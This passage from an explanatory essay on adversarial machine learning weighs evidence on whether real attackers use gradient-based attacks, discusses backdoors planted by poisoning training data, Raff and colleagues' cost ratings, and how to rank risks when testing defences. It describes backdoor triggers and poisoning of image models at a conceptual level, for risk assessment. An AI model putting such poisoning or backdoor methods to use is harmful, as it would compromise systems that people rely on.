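On the other side, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on unlikely attackers draws attention away from what criminals do. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, 63% tested attacks or defences on images, but only 20% used real machine learning systems and 27% never mentioned cost. They also examined a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 web pages. They went through about half of these and selected the first 100 that might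 have been adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping or stretching a company's logo, and nothing suggested that they had calculated gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors. It points out that real attackers can't access a deployed detector's gradients, while most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources.

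The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it excluded any attack that convinced the detector a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that, for any particular page, they can't rule out that the attacker used gradients. In slides from 2023, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

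Criminals who never calculate gradients may still find similar weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same strategy as a gradient attack but tries random changes and keeps the best one. This attacker may need more attempts, but a defence that only hides gradients won't necessarily stop the attack.

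The argument about gradients also matters little for the simplest backdoors. Adding photographs of people in purple sunglasses to a training set requires no gradients. Doubts about gradients matter more for bit flips and optimised triggers.

Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge and "impractical" for those with full knowledge. They searched for real cases, mainly in ATLAS, and found no poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge among the eight examples they kept. But they had excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages. Those users changed a model just by submitting inputs, though Tay wasn't a vision model and they didn't plant a backdoor.

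Their ratings also depend on how they measure the rate of attacks. They compare an ordinary model with a "robust" one that resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of its predictions made on attacked inputs. If every mistake is equally harmful, the robust model is worthwhile when it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the company should accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points. This calculation ignores the cost of training and assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model.

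For a backdoor, p may be tiny because the attacker might use it only once. Raff and colleagues set p close to zero for poisoning and conclude that the risk is close to zero too, even though they rate the cost of an attack as large. If one prediction in a million is an attack, but a successful attack costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary mistake, their original cost equation gives a break-even loss of about 0.94 points, almost the same as before. They say their ratings apply to an average company, but a company whose cameras read stop signs may well have costs this unequal.

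### Testing a defence and ranking risks

The two sides disagree less when testing a defence is treated separately from ranking risks. Vassilev and colleagues give worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues also think researchers can appropriately assume that attackers have perfect knowledge, but they think companies can reasonably prioritise more common threats. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with partial knowledge of a system, since many real attackers have only that.

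A test against an informed attacker shows how much protection remains if the defence becomes public. The ranking should then account for how many attackers are likely to be informed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the camera company adds a detector that misses 10% of backdoored models when the attacker doesn't know about it and 80% when he does. If one contractor in ten would know about the detector, it would miss 17% of backdoors on average, and the contractor's overall chance would fall from 7.2% to 1.2%. If half would know, the chance would be 3.2%, and if all would know, 5.8%. A company that tested the detector only against uninformed attackers would estimate the chance at 0.7%.

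Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what an attacker knows, and gives no reason to assume that he can change whatever he likes. Grosse and colleagues complained that research assumes attackers have too much access. For poisoning, assuming full knowledge often favors the attacker much less than assuming too much access, since *Eminence* was almost as successful when the attacker knew less about the victim. An assessor can therefore assume that the contractor knows the company's architecture and detector without distorting the result much, but should have evidence for how many photographs he can supply.
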